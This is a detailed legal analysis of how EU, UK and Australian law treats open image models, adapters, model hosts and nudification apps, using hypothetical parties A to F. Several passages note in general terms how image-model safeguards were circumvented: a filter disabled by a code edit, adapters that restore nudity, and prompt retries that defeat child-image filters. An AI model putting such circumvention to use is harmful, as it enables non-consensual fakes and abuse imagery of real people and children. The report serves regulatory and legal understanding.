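The AI Act regulates suppliers before any harm occurs. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke, it generally exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but not if they are high-risk, fall under the bans in Article 5, or are subject to the transparency duties in Article 50. An open licence therefore does not exempt A from the ban on sexual deepfakes.

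Article 50 requires providers of generative systems to mark their output as AI-generated in a form that software can read. The grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December 2026, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Marking doesn't stop users from making fake nudes, but it may help investigators recognise them.

The Act has separate rules for *general-purpose AI models*. Under Commission guidelines summarised by EU Reporter (2025), a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Early image models may fall below that threshold. Training Stable Diffusion 1.x took about 150,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, each of which can do at most 312 trillion operations a second. That would be 1.7 × 10²³ operations at full speed, but training rarely runs at much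 more than a third of that speed, so the real total was probably nearer 5 × 10²². Larger and newer models are more likely to qualify.

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open general-purpose models from preparing the technical documents that other developers must keep for regulators and business customers, provided they publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. The licence must also let people use, change and share the model freely, so a model restricted to non-commercial use doesn't qualify. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations.

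Every developer of a general-purpose model must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The summary may help F's lawyers, because the Commission's template has developers list the largest web domains they collected data from. A list that included pornographic sites would make it hard for A to claim that it had filtered out nudity.

Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Training B's adapter for ten hours on one chip at 100 trillion operations a second takes 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. B would need about 9,000 times as much to reach the threshold, even for a model at the bottom of the range.

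### The ban on sexual deepfake systems

The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament each added a version of it in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The final text is in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

It covers systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers systems that produce CSAM. A supplier breaks either ban only if one of these is true:

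- producing such material is the system's intended purpose
- the system's design or abilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

This is much narrower than Minnesota's HF 1606. A woman can consent to a nude picture of herself, and a realistic picture of somebody in swimwear is lawful as long as it exposes no intimate parts. A general-purpose system with good safeguards doesn't become illegal because one user gets past them.

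AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German non-profit that studies automated systems, had asked for something similar in April. It supported a ban limited to systems without adequate safeguards and warned against overregulating open-source development.

### Does the ban reach bare weights?

The ban applies to AI *systems*, which the AI Act's original preamble distinguishes from models. A model is a component, and becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. If A uploads only a file of weights, it has a good argument that it has not supplied a system.

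That argument gets weaker when a release includes more than the model. Stable Diffusion 1.0 came with code for running the model and a filter for sexual images, which together look much more like a system. The amendment's preamble also lists data cleaning and refusal training as possible safeguards, and developers apply both to the model. It refers to "open-source releases" when discussing what suppliers must do about misuse, so legislators evidently expected the ban to affect some open releases. But they could have written "system or model", as they did elsewhere in the Act, and a court might hesitate to add "model" when the penalty is so large.

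The European Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Even the final version will not bind the courts.

It is also unclear whether the ban covers older models. The Act defines placing something on the market as making it available there for the first time, so A could argue that it did this with its 2024 model before the ban existed. But the Commission's announcement makes no exception for older systems, and a regulator could treat each new version as a new release.

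### Which safeguards are enough?

The preamble lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the prohibited material, or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Of the listed safeguards, A can build only data cleaning and refusal training into its weights.

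Much depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Switching off Stable Diffusion's original filter took only a small code edit, so a regulator would probably not consider that filter much of a safeguard. Training an adapter on hundreds of nude photographs is more plausibly a significant modification. If it is, A's model could comply even though B can retrain it, provided that the model doesn't produce fake nudes as released. Loading an adapter that B has already trained is harder to classify, because it changes what the model can do but takes only a few clicks.

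Filtering is more useful to A under the ban than the experiments on retraining suggest, because it would only need to withstand easy attacks.

The ban on CSAM systems will be harder for A to comply with. Experiments by Creţu and colleagues suggest that users could get past a filter on pictures of children just by trying more prompts, without any technical modification. A developer that wants its model to draw lawful adult nudes would have to show that something else reliably prevents it from drawing nude children, and with open weights the developer has few ways to do so.

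The amendment eases one of A's problems with testing. The ban on CSAM systems doesn't apply where national law recognises a "without right" defence, and the preamble gives legitimate red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) as an example. The amendment doesn't create a defence in countries that lack one, so A still needs to check the criminal law where its testers work.

A must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report. For an open release, the preamble requires only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the developer distributes the system. A could probably comply by withdrawing the weak version from its page and publishing a better one.

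### The first days of the ban

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky notes that for small and medium-sized firms the limit is whichever is lower. A large developer with a turnover of €1 billion could owe €70 million, but if D is a small company with a turnover of €2 million, its maximum fine is €140,000. That may not be much of a deterrent to three people running a profitable nudification app.

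*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Most seemed to rely on asking users to confirm that they had consent, which is not a reliable way to collect it. At least two sent photographs to a model labelled Qwen, the name of an open-weight family from Alibaba.

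Mantzarlis also tested ten sites with an AI-generated picture of a nonexistent person. None rejected it because of its content, and six showed a nude result for free. The law doesn't prohibit undressing an imaginary person, so the test doesn't prove a violation, but it suggests that the sites have no filter against nudity and depend entirely on their consent forms. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators run a proper test using real photographs that people have donated for the purpose.

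The European Commission has started with the services people use to find these apps. It used its powers under the Digital Services Act to send questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, none of which is primarily a model host.

### Criminal law

EU criminal directives concentrate on the people who make and share the pictures. The 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states, by June 2027, to punish people who publish intimate pictures without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm. The offence includes making and then publishing a fake that shows someone in sexually explicit activity, but it is less clear that a fake of a woman simply standing naked qualifies. E doesn't commit the offence by making a picture and keeping it. Supplying a tool isn't a separate crime, although member states must punish people who aid or abet the publication.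 To charge A, a prosecutor would therefore need to prove that A was an accomplice under national rules such as Germany's.

The 2011 directive on child sexual abuse covers realistic images of children as well as photographs, but it doesn't specifically criminalise software for making them. The Commission proposed a revision in February 2024, and in June 2025 the European Parliament voted to add offences for AI systems designed or adapted primarily for child sexual abuse. Such an offence would cover an adapter that B trained for that purpose, but not A's general model. The 2011 directive was still in force in July 2026, when legislators used its definitions for the AI Act's ban.

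### A company's release and a hobbyist's

The AI Act's definition of a provider, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter II*, covers anyone who develops a system and places it on the market under their own name, including an individual who gives it away. But placing a system on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. The ban also covers "putting into service", which includes supplying a system directly to a *deployer* for first use, but someone who uses AI for purely personal purposes isn't a deployer. So neither part of the ban probably applies to a hobbyist who shares a free tool with other private individuals, or to a teenager who uses it at home.

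| Supplier | Product Liability Directive | AI Act's ban |
|---|---|---|
| A, a company that gives its weights away | Probably liable for defects, if the release promotes its business | Applies if the release amounts to a system |
| A, if it is instead a hobbyist or university group | Probably excluded | Probably doesn't apply |
| B, an unpaid hobbyist | Excluded | Probably doesn't apply, even to an adapter for undressing people |
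| B, if it charges for its adapters | Liable as a manufacturer | Applies if B sells a working system; unclear for a bare adapter |
| C, the host | Liable only in narrow cases, such as when it sells a trader's product as if it were its own | Not the provider of files that others upload; less clear for apps it runs on its own computers |
| D, the app company | Liable for the whole app, including the open model inside it | Applies, because undressing people is the app's purpose |

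The commercial test protects volunteers from rules designed for businesses, which is sensible for most open-source work. It makes less sense for B, whose free adapter may do more damage than many paid products. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* argues that third parties who deliberately remove a system's safeguards should be liable. EU law places liability on D but not reliably on B.

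Suppose A, a company, effectively filters nudity out of its training data, B trains an adapter that restores the model's ability to generate it, and E downloads both for free and runs them at home. A can argue that the model was safe when it left A's control. B falls outside the Directive and probably outside the ban, and C may not know about the adapter until F complains. F can sue E or, if she can identify B, bring a fault-based claim against B under national law.

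## What do the United Kingdom and Australia require?

EU law largely spares B, the unpaid hobbyist, because it mainly regulates businesses. British criminal law has no such exception. Since June 2026, anyone in England and Wales who makes or supplies a nudification tool has risked prison, even if the tool is free. Australia puts most of the burden on C. Its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has written rules specifically for sites that let people upload AI models, and Hugging Face has changed its terms in response.

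### Three British offences

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, contains one offence about tools for making CSAM and another about tools for faking intimate images of adults. An earlier Act makes it an offence to create the fake images themselves, and that offence took effect under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*.

| | CSAM image generators | Nudification tools | Fake intimate images of adults |
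|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | Not by 25 August 2026 | Since 29 June 2026 | Since 6 February 2026 |
| Criminal act | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering a tool | Making, adapting, supplying or offering a tool | Creating an image without consent, or asking for one |
| Test of purpose | "Made or adapted" for creating abuse images, with no further definition | What a reasonable person would think the tool was for, given all the circumstances | None, because the offence concerns images |
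| State of mind | For possession and supply, the defendant must prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the tool was | The supplier's own view does not decide the matter | Intention to create or request the image, without a reasonable belief in consent |
| Other main defences | Crime prevention; not having asked for the tool or kept it unreasonably long | Crime prevention; having taken all reasonable steps against nonconsensual use | Reasonable excuse |
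| Hosts | Exempt if they did not know what a user's file was and remove it promptly once they do | The same | No special rule |

British law already prohibited AI-generated abuse images, but not models fine-tuned to produce them. The government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that offenders train ordinary models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation found one anonymous web page with links to models of 128 named victims. Once the Act's new offence takes effect, possessing such a model will carry up to five years in prison. As under Tennessee's law, prosecutors won't have to show that anyone used the model to commit a crime.

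Both tool offences apply to a "thing", which includes information in electronic form. This clearly covers model weights, so prosecutors do not have to argue over whether a file is a product, a system or, as in *Getty v. Stability AI*, an "article".

A's general model should fall outside the CSAM offence because A made it to draw pictures of all kinds. The government says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", but that assurance doesn't bind a court. The Act doesn't specify whether a tool's purpose depends only on its maker's intent or also on what the tool is suited to. This could matter to a developer that knowingly trained on abuse images but didn't want its model to produce more of them.

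Parliament was more explicit about nudification tools. The test under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is what a reasonable person would think, so D can't avoid liability by calling its app an art tool if it advertises the app as a way to undress celebrities. For A, the circumstances include the model's lawful uses, how A described it and perhaps what A knew about its users. A is probably safe from liability for an ordinary release, but probably not if it promotes the model for undressing people in photographs.

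The offence covers tools for making intimate images of a person even if that person consents, but the supplier has a defence if it proves that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without consent. A service for consenting adults can therefore operate lawfully, but it would have to check consent properly. Such a service can't operate lawfully under Minnesota's strict-liability rule.

This defence is difficult for a publisher of weights, which can't check anyone's consent. If a jury decided that A had supplied its model as a nudification tool, the prosecutor could argue that keeping the model on A's own servers would have been a reasonable step. A is much safer if the offence doesn't apply to it than if it has to rely on this defence.

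B's adapter for nudity is a borderline case. If B made it for drawing imaginary people, it isn't a tool for making intimate images "of a person". Sample fakes of actresses on the download page, or instructions for using the adapter on photographs, would make that purpose hard to believe. The maximum sentence is three years.

Possessing a nudification tool is not an offence, so E can lawfully keep A's model and B's adapter at home. E commits a crime by using them to make a fake nude of F, an adult, without her consent, even if no one else sees it. E would also commit a crime by using D's app instead, because the law also punishes people who request such an image.

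C's exemption covers *storing* a user's file. If C also runs an undressing app on its own computers, a prosecutor could argue that C is supplying a service, which also counts as a "thing". British companies can commit both tool offences abroad, and managers who consent to their company's offence are also guilty. A foreign developer is harder to prosecute because the Crown might have to show that offering a download to people in London amounts to supplying it there.

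### Permission to test for CSAM

In November 2025, supporters of a testing defence told the House of Lords that developers risk prosecution when they check their models for CSAM (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The government had announced its plan for a new law two weeks earlier (*New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, 2025).

The Act lets a minister make regulations that give authorised testers a defence, subject to conditions. Hanson (2025) explains in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* that the defence can cover specified offences involving CSAM, extreme pornography and NCII. It can also apply to tests of whether a model gives advice on grooming children. According to the government's factsheet, ministers can also permit organisations to possess models made for abuse to study them.

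An authorised developer could test directly whether a model generates CSAM, instead of relying on substitutes such as pictures of children in glasses. Failing the test would not by itself make A's model an illegal image generator, because the offence depends on what A made the model for. F could still cite the failure in a negligence case. B, who tests adapters at home without authorisation, would have no protection.

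### What the Online Safety Act asks of a host

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 regulates *user-to-user services*, on which people can encounter what other users upload. C runs such a service, and the Act defines content broadly enough to include data files. C has to assess the risk of illegal content on its site, take proportionate measures against it, and remove it quickly after learning of it. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

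C's duties clearly cover sample pictures. Whether they cover an adapter depends on whether possessing or distributing that file is an offence, so the new tool offences matter to C even if nobody prosecutes C. A's own download page is not a user-to-user service if only A can post there. D's app may also fall outside these duties if customers can't see one another's pictures.

Two further rules concern the pictures. Some user-to-user services must register with the National Crime Agency and report child abuse content they detect, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports*. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) explains that the 2026 Act also provides for a duty to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours, with personal criminal liability for noncompliance. Platforms must also stop people from uploading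 the images again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). Like the American takedown duty, this one covers the fakes on B's page but not B's adapter.

### Australia's rules for model hosts

Australia's rules address the adapter more directly. Since 22 December 2024, eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) has regulated *model distribution platforms*. A site belongs to this class if making machine learning models available is one of its purposes and it lets users upload them. The standard applies wherever the site is based, but only to its service to people in Australia. C must:

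- require account holders to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that a model they upload will generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, and enforce that term
- take appropriate action if it learns that the account holder or somebody in Australia has used a hosted model to make such material
- remove such material from the site and close the accounts of repeat offenders
- run systems that deter and disrupt attempts to use the site for it
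- let Australians report a model for what it generates, investigate, and tell them the outcome.

What is appropriate depends on the risk and on the site's scale and reach. One example in the standard is limiting access to a model. Companies that break eSafety's rules face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The standard does not ordinarily require model hosts to carry out a risk assessment. The duties to act on a model do not cover sexual fakes of adults. A separate code, eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025), gives model hosts duties for other kinds of harmful material.

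A has no duties as a model host if only A can upload to its download page. But if A publishes through C, it must accept C's terms, including the one about minimising risk. The standard therefore puts contractual pressure on A and B without regulating either as a host.

D faces stricter rules because of what its app can do. A service counts as a *high impact generative AI* service if people can use it to generate material such as explicit pornography, unless its controls make that risk immaterial. D must prevent the app from producing child exploitation material, test its models regularly and act on the results. Under the standard, if D can't fully control a model because it didn't build it, D must rely on other safeguards.

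C avoids these stricter rules even if it lets people run hosted models on its site, because the standard expressly excludes model distribution platforms with this feature from the category of high impact generative AI services. This exclusion is generous to a site like Hugging Face, whose Spaces do much the same thing as D's app.

### GitHub, Hugging Face and a nudification company

Letters released by eSafety (2026) show how broadly the regulator interprets the rules. In May 2025 it told GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that it was a model distribution platform. eSafety cited research indicating that people had used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to create CSAM and that the model's training data had included CSAM. It understood that, although the original might be gone, the same or substantially the same model was still on GitHub, and it asked what GitHub was doing about it.

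GitHub answered that it blocks ordinary files over 100 MiB, while models usually take up several gigabytes. Its separate service for large files also has limits, and few people use it. In June eSafety replied that distributing models need only be one of the site's purposes, and that a site can be badly suited to uploads without prohibiting them. Users could also split a model into several files. GitHub's argument is even weaker for LoRA adapters, because many fit under the limit. GitHub then objected that it couldn't detect the misuse of models it doesn't run. The published letters don't resolve the dispute.

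In Australia, a host's duty to act on a model begins when it learns that the account holder or someone in Australia has misused the model. Research showing misuse somewhere in the world may not be enough, and GitHub could have made this point about Stable Diffusion. eSafety had more relevant evidence about Hugging Face. It reported in November 2025 that Australians had downloaded models from hosts like Hugging Face and used them to make exploitation material, including depictions of real children and abuse survivors.

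In that announcement, eSafety said Hugging Face had changed its terms to require all account holders to minimise the risk of such misuse. Hugging Face must now enforce those terms when it learns of a breach. The change is modest because it relies on a contract term. AI Forensics' tests the following summer don't show that Hugging Face broke the Australian standard, because the models in those tests undressed an AI-generated adult.

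The same announcement reported that a British company had blocked Australian users from its three popular nudification services after an official warning in September 2025. The services had been receiving about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. The company advertised undressing "any girl" and offered "schoolgirl" images. Britain had no specific offence of supplying such tools at the time, but a British company that offered the same services today would risk prosecution at home, even if all its customers were abroad.

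### Australia's new duty of care

On 25 November 2026 Australia's Parliament passed a broader law, the Digital Duty of Care Act. It includes a right to sue platforms and fines of up to 5% of global revenue, according to *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026). *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) reports that online services must also assess their risks in writing every year. A government paper from May, *Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (Australian Department of Infrastructure, 2026), said the duty would cover hosting services and many image generators, so C and D should both expect to comply.

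The Australian Department of Infrastructure's September draft, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), would also give eSafety a new power to order app stores and search engines to remove an app, or links to a website, within 24 hours. The power would apply to apps and sites designed or used predominantly to generate fake nudes. It would make D harder to find, but it would not make D's business a crime or let eSafety order C to delete a model.

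The draft would also have repealed the existing industry standards a year after royal assent. If the final Act kept that provision, the rules written specifically for model hosts will end in late 2027 at the earliest, and C's obligations will then depend on the general duty.

| Party | United Kingdom | Australia, under the current standard |
|---|---|---|
| A, developer | Outside the tool offences unless it made or supplied the model for abuse images or fake nudes | No host duties for its own page; bound by C's terms if it publishes there |
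| B, modifier | Guilty if a reasonable person would think the adapter was for undressing real people; once the CSAM offence begins, also guilty if it is for abuse images | Bound by C's terms, and C may remove the adapter |
| C, host | Exempt for stored files until it knows what they are; must deal with illegal content | Must act on models it knows people have misused for child exploitation or terrorist material |
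| D, app company | Guilty unless it proves that it took all reasonable steps | Must prevent child exploitation material, test its models and fix problems |

### Does a test of purpose miss the most harmful models?

A test of purpose can miss a model that people use to make many sexual fakes of real people. Suppose people in Britain make 50 million pictures a year with A's model, and 0.2% of them, or 100,000, are such fakes. D's app, which runs on a different model, makes 5,000 pictures a year, nearly all of them fakes. D commits the offence and A almost certainly doesn't, although people make about 20 times as many fakes with A's model. The Australian draft's alternative test of predominant use would not cover A either, because 99.8% of the pictures made with its model are not sexual fakes.

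Purpose is still a sensible test for a crime. A test based on the number of fakes would make the developer of any sufficiently popular image model a criminal, however careful it was. But Britain has no civil or regulatory rule requiring A to filter its training data. The EU's ban can apply to a general-purpose system that lacks adequate safeguards, while the British offences give A little reason to add safeguards once its model clearly has other purposes.

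Adapters create a second gap because each part of a tool can have an innocent purpose. One hobbyist might upload an adapter for adult nudity, and another might upload one that reproduces a 15-year-old singer's face for fan art. A user could then combine them to make an abuse image. The CSAM offence covers tools for "facilitating" such images, but a prosecutor would still have to prove what each hobbyist's adapter was for. The user would be easiest to convict, having combined the adapters for that purpose.

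Australia's standard closes part of this gap. C must act once it knows that a user in Australia has made child exploitation material with a model, even if the developer didn't intend this and most users are innocent. C doesn't have to delete every general model after one report. It could reasonably restrict an old, unfiltered version and keep a safer one, or remove the face adapter and leave the base model available.

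### Do duties on hosts just move the files?

Users have copied adapters to Hugging Face after Civitai banned them. The Australian standard applies to both of these large hosts, so moving files between them does not avoid it. However, eSafety would struggle to collect a fine from a small site with no staff or assets in Australia. People can also pass files directly to one another, which leaves no host to regulate.

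Australia's eSafety commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, expected the British company's withdrawal to have a "tangible impact" on the number of children harmed, but eSafety published no figures on how many of the company's visitors went to other services or disguised their location. Some probably gave up, but a committed offender who already has the files would be unaffected.

In Britain, possessing an adapter made to generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a crime wherever the file came from. The offence therefore deals with someone who moves such an adapter from Hugging Face to a private drive better than a duty on hosts can. No equivalent possession offence covers nudification tools, so people who downloaded a nudification adapter before the host deleted it can lawfully keep it. The police can act only when one of them passes it on or uses it to make a fake.

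## Has legal risk changed what is released and hosted?

Hosts and developers have tightened their rules repeatedly since 2024, and several have cited the law as a reason. The clearest legal effects are limited to one country or state. There is much less evidence that fear of liability for users' content has stopped a developer from publishing weights.

### What would count as evidence

A company may remove a model because it fears a lawsuit, bad press, the loss of a payment provider, or losing money on the product. To attribute a removal to legal risk with any confidence, one needs the date of the decision, the company's stated reason, and some way to rule out the other explanations.

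The best way to tell whether legal risk caused a change is to compare places. If a company changes its service only where a new law applies, bad publicity is an unlikely cause, because people elsewhere read the same news. Comparing the decision with the statute also helps, since a company that does far more than the law requires, or acts long before the deadline, probably has another reason. Companies' own explanations should be treated with some caution, because blaming the law can be a convenient way to answer angry users.

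| Decision | Date | Reason given | Evidence that law caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta withholds some open Llama models from the EU | 2024 | Unpredictable European regulation | Strong, but the dispute was mainly about privacy |
| Tencent's licence for HunyuanVideo excludes the EU, the UK and South Korea | December 2024 | None in the licence | Moderate |
| Civitai bans models of real people | May 2025 | Payment partners and new laws | Weak for law, strong for payment companies |
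| Hugging Face removes some celebrity adapters | July 2025 | Its own guidelines | Weak |
| Civitai blocks British visitors | July 2025 | The Online Safety Act | Strong |
| Stability AI prohibits sexually explicit output | July 2025 | None in Civitai's account | Weak |
| Google withdraws Gemma from AI Studio | Autumn 2025 | People were misusing a developer tool | Weak to moderate |
| Hugging Face makes uploaders minimise the risk of abuse material | By November 2025 | Australian rules, according to the regulator | Fairly strong |
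| xAI disables nudification in Minnesota | August 2026 | Minnesota's law | Strong, but for a hosted service |

### Civitai's ban and the copies on Hugging Face

Civitai began tightening its rules in April 2025. It banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped users from earning money from real people's likenesses, and made those likenesses harder to find. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* attributes these changes to pressure from payment companies.

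On 22 May Civitai went further and announced that it would remove every model and image depicting a real person. The ban included innocent material, such as fan art of Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) described the change as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to be finished that week. The notice also cited the EU's AI Act and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump had signed three days earlier.

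Neither the TAKE IT DOWN Act nor the AI Act required the ban. The TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't cover models, and its removal duties were a year away. The AI Act's labelling duty for deepfakes was more than a year away and didn't require anyone to delete a model. The payment companies had set a deadline of a few days. Biometric Update reports that Civitai's payment processor suspended its services at about the same time because of nonconsensual content on the site. A rival site, Tensor.Art, "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models under similar pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

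In *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), Civitai recalled doubting whether it would ever get standard payment processing, because even processors that specialise in risky businesses were nervous. In October 2025 it launched a version of the site that takes credit cards through Stripe, and it credited its improved moderation for the deal.

Legal risk may still have had an indirect effect through payment companies, which can be sued too. In 2022 a federal judge in California let a woman's claim against Visa proceed. Visa had processed payments for the owner of Pornhub, which had hosted a sexual video of her as a child. California's AB 621 has since added to the legal risk for companies that serve nudification sites, though it took effect only after Civitai's ban. Civitai didn't explain why its payment partners objected, so outsiders can't tell how much of their concern was legal.

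Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after the ban. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that people had downloaded deepfake models, most of them hosted on Civitai, more than 15 million times since November 2022. In a sample of 2,000 such models, 96% targeted identifiable women.

But Civitai had let uploaders keep access for a short time, and volunteers used that time to organise efforts on the chat service Discord to save the models. One program copied models to Hugging Face in batches. Using the Zurich researchers' list, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the deleted models there in July 2025, roughly a tenth of the known deletions. This is probably an undercount, since it includes only the copies that a reporter could match.

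The volunteers gave the copies generic names such as "Test model", so someone who searched Hugging Face for an actress's name would not find the model of her. Users had to know about an index site that linked each old Civitai page to its new copy. The ban made these adapters harder for casual users to find but did little to stop determined users. The index also listed the models' digital fingerprints, which Hugging Face could have used to find exact copies.

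After journalists at Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of links that month, it removed some of the models and left others, including a video model of an actress with a description that referred to a film she made at 15. Its spokeswoman asked people to report such content. Hugging Face was also inconsistent about hacking models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the site took down one model marketed for "offensive cyber" in October 2026 but left up others with much the same marketing. The company did not explain the difference. These uneven removals suggest that Hugging Face was responding to particular complaints more than to a legal rule. Its change of terms for Australian regulators is better evidence that the law influenced it, because the new term closely follows what the Australian standard requires.

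### Changes that stop at a border

Civitai blocked visitors from the United Kingdom late on 24 July 2025, the day before the Online Safety Act's main child-protection duties began. The forum post *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository* reproduces its notice, in which Civitai complained of biometric age checks, complex risk assessments and personal liability for staff, and concluded that compliance was not feasible "with a team of our size". The block's timing, stated reason and location are all consistent with the law being the cause. Bad press would not have given Civitai a reason to leave Britain but stay in Ireland.

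The Act made Civitai withdraw from the UK, but it did not make any model unavailable there. Users could still disguise their location or get many of the same files elsewhere. Linklaters reports that blocking British users can take a service outside the Act's scope, although Ofcom has warned that it will still enforce the rules if a block is "ineffective and/or not consistently maintained". The duties Civitai listed also apply to many sites that have nothing to do with AI.

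xAI's response to Minnesota's nudification law was more precise. xAI told the court that it had disabled nudification for users in the state and added location controls to Grok's image tools. Ticong reports that xAI also moderated more than 10% more of the image-editing prompts from Minnesota. Its own policy already prohibited nudifying real people everywhere, so the law seems to have changed how strictly xAI enforced a rule it already had. xAI was suing to overturn the law and had an interest in emphasising its costs, but the admission also hurt its case. Judge Frank took the changes into account when he refused to block the law in September.

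Legislators hope for this kind of result, but a publisher of weights can't make the same change to copies that people have already downloaded.

### What developers have changed

Publishers of model weights sometimes use licences to exclude users in particular places. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold its coming models that handle images as well as text from the EU, blaming the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, gave no rights in those models to people living in the EU or companies based there. Text-only versions remained available. The decision has a date, a stated legal reason and a geographical limit, so it is good evidence that law can affect an open release. But Meta was then arguing with European regulators about training on people's Facebook and Instagram posts, so the episode does not show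 that liability for users' deepfakes has had this effect.

Tencent's licence for HunyuanVideo, an open video model from December 2024, excludes the EU, the UK and South Korea. The choice of places suggests a legal motive, but Tencent doesn't explain the choice in the licence. The exclusion may reduce Tencent's exposure to European claims without keeping the model out of Europe, because people there can still download copies uploaded by others.

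Other developers have changed what they allow people to make. From 31 July 2025, Stability AI prohibited sexually explicit output from its main current models. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) reports that Civitai took down fewer than 6,000 images and stopped running 563 adapters and other derivatives on its own servers, but people could still download all 563. The change did not affect Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL, which came out under older licences. Kamachee and colleagues had found about 56,000 models tagged as sexual on Civitai for those two generations, roughly a hundred times the number of derivatives affected by the new policy.

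Stability's policy took effect two days before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began, and the two may be connected. The company also sells to advertising and entertainment businesses, which have their own reasons to avoid a supplier associated with pornography. Commercial pressure can loosen restrictions too, if Stability did drop its nudity filter after users complained about version 2.0.

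When Black Forest Labs released the weights of its image editor FLUX.1 Kontext in mid-2025, it reported filtering sexual material from the training data, working with the Internet Watch Foundation, and fine-tuning the model against abuse. Under the licence, people who deploy the model must also filter or review its output. A negligence lawyer would recommend these precautions, but a careful company might take them without any threat of a lawsuit.

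### Google, Gemma and a false accusation

The best-known withdrawal of an open model concerned allegedly defamatory text from Gemma, a family of language models whose weights Google publishes. In October 2025 the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware for at least $15 million, alleging that its AI models, including Gemma, had produced false claims that he had committed sexual assault and other crimes. About a week later, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained to Google that Gemma had generated a false rape allegation against her, and called this defamation.

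Google promptly removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out models. Google said non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, which it had never meant the model to answer. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface, and anyone could still download the weights.

A pending lawsuit over the same model and a senator's public accusation both make a legal motive plausible, though the accusation would have embarrassed Google even if defamation law didn't exist. Google withdrew only a hosted version, where its own servers would have sent any further false statements to readers.

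*Starbuck v. Google* may show whether that distinction matters. Defamation requires the defendant to communicate a false statement to someone other than its victim. When Google runs the model, its servers generate and deliver the words. If E runs Gemma at home, Google has only supplied the model's weights, months earlier, and E is the only person who reads the output. In November 2025 Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that Starbuck had not identified anyone who was misled. A ruling on that ground would not settle how defamation law applies to open weights.

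### The people who make adapters

For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 adults in the United States who adapt image models and share the results, 17 of them as a hobby alongside other work. Twelve wanted platforms to prohibit models capable of serious harm. Seven objected to strict rules, partly because they couldn't be sure their own models were safe. They hadn't trained the base model and couldn't see what people did with their own versions. One had found other people using his model, without his permission, to make pornography.

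The researchers showed participants two proposed tools: a form for disclosing a model's base, training data and safety checks, and a visible mark on each picture that linked to the model behind it. Many participants saw the tools as protection for themselves, although developers usually present such tools as a way to be open with the public. Eight thought the form could set limits for users and make clear who was to blame if somebody ignored them. Some liked the mark because it would advertise their work.

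This protection is weaker than they may have hoped, because B's conditions don't bind F. If a fake nude carried a mark linking to B's adapter, the mark would also let her lawyers find out who B is, which is one of their hardest problems. One participant worried that these marks would reveal more about creators than they wanted to share.

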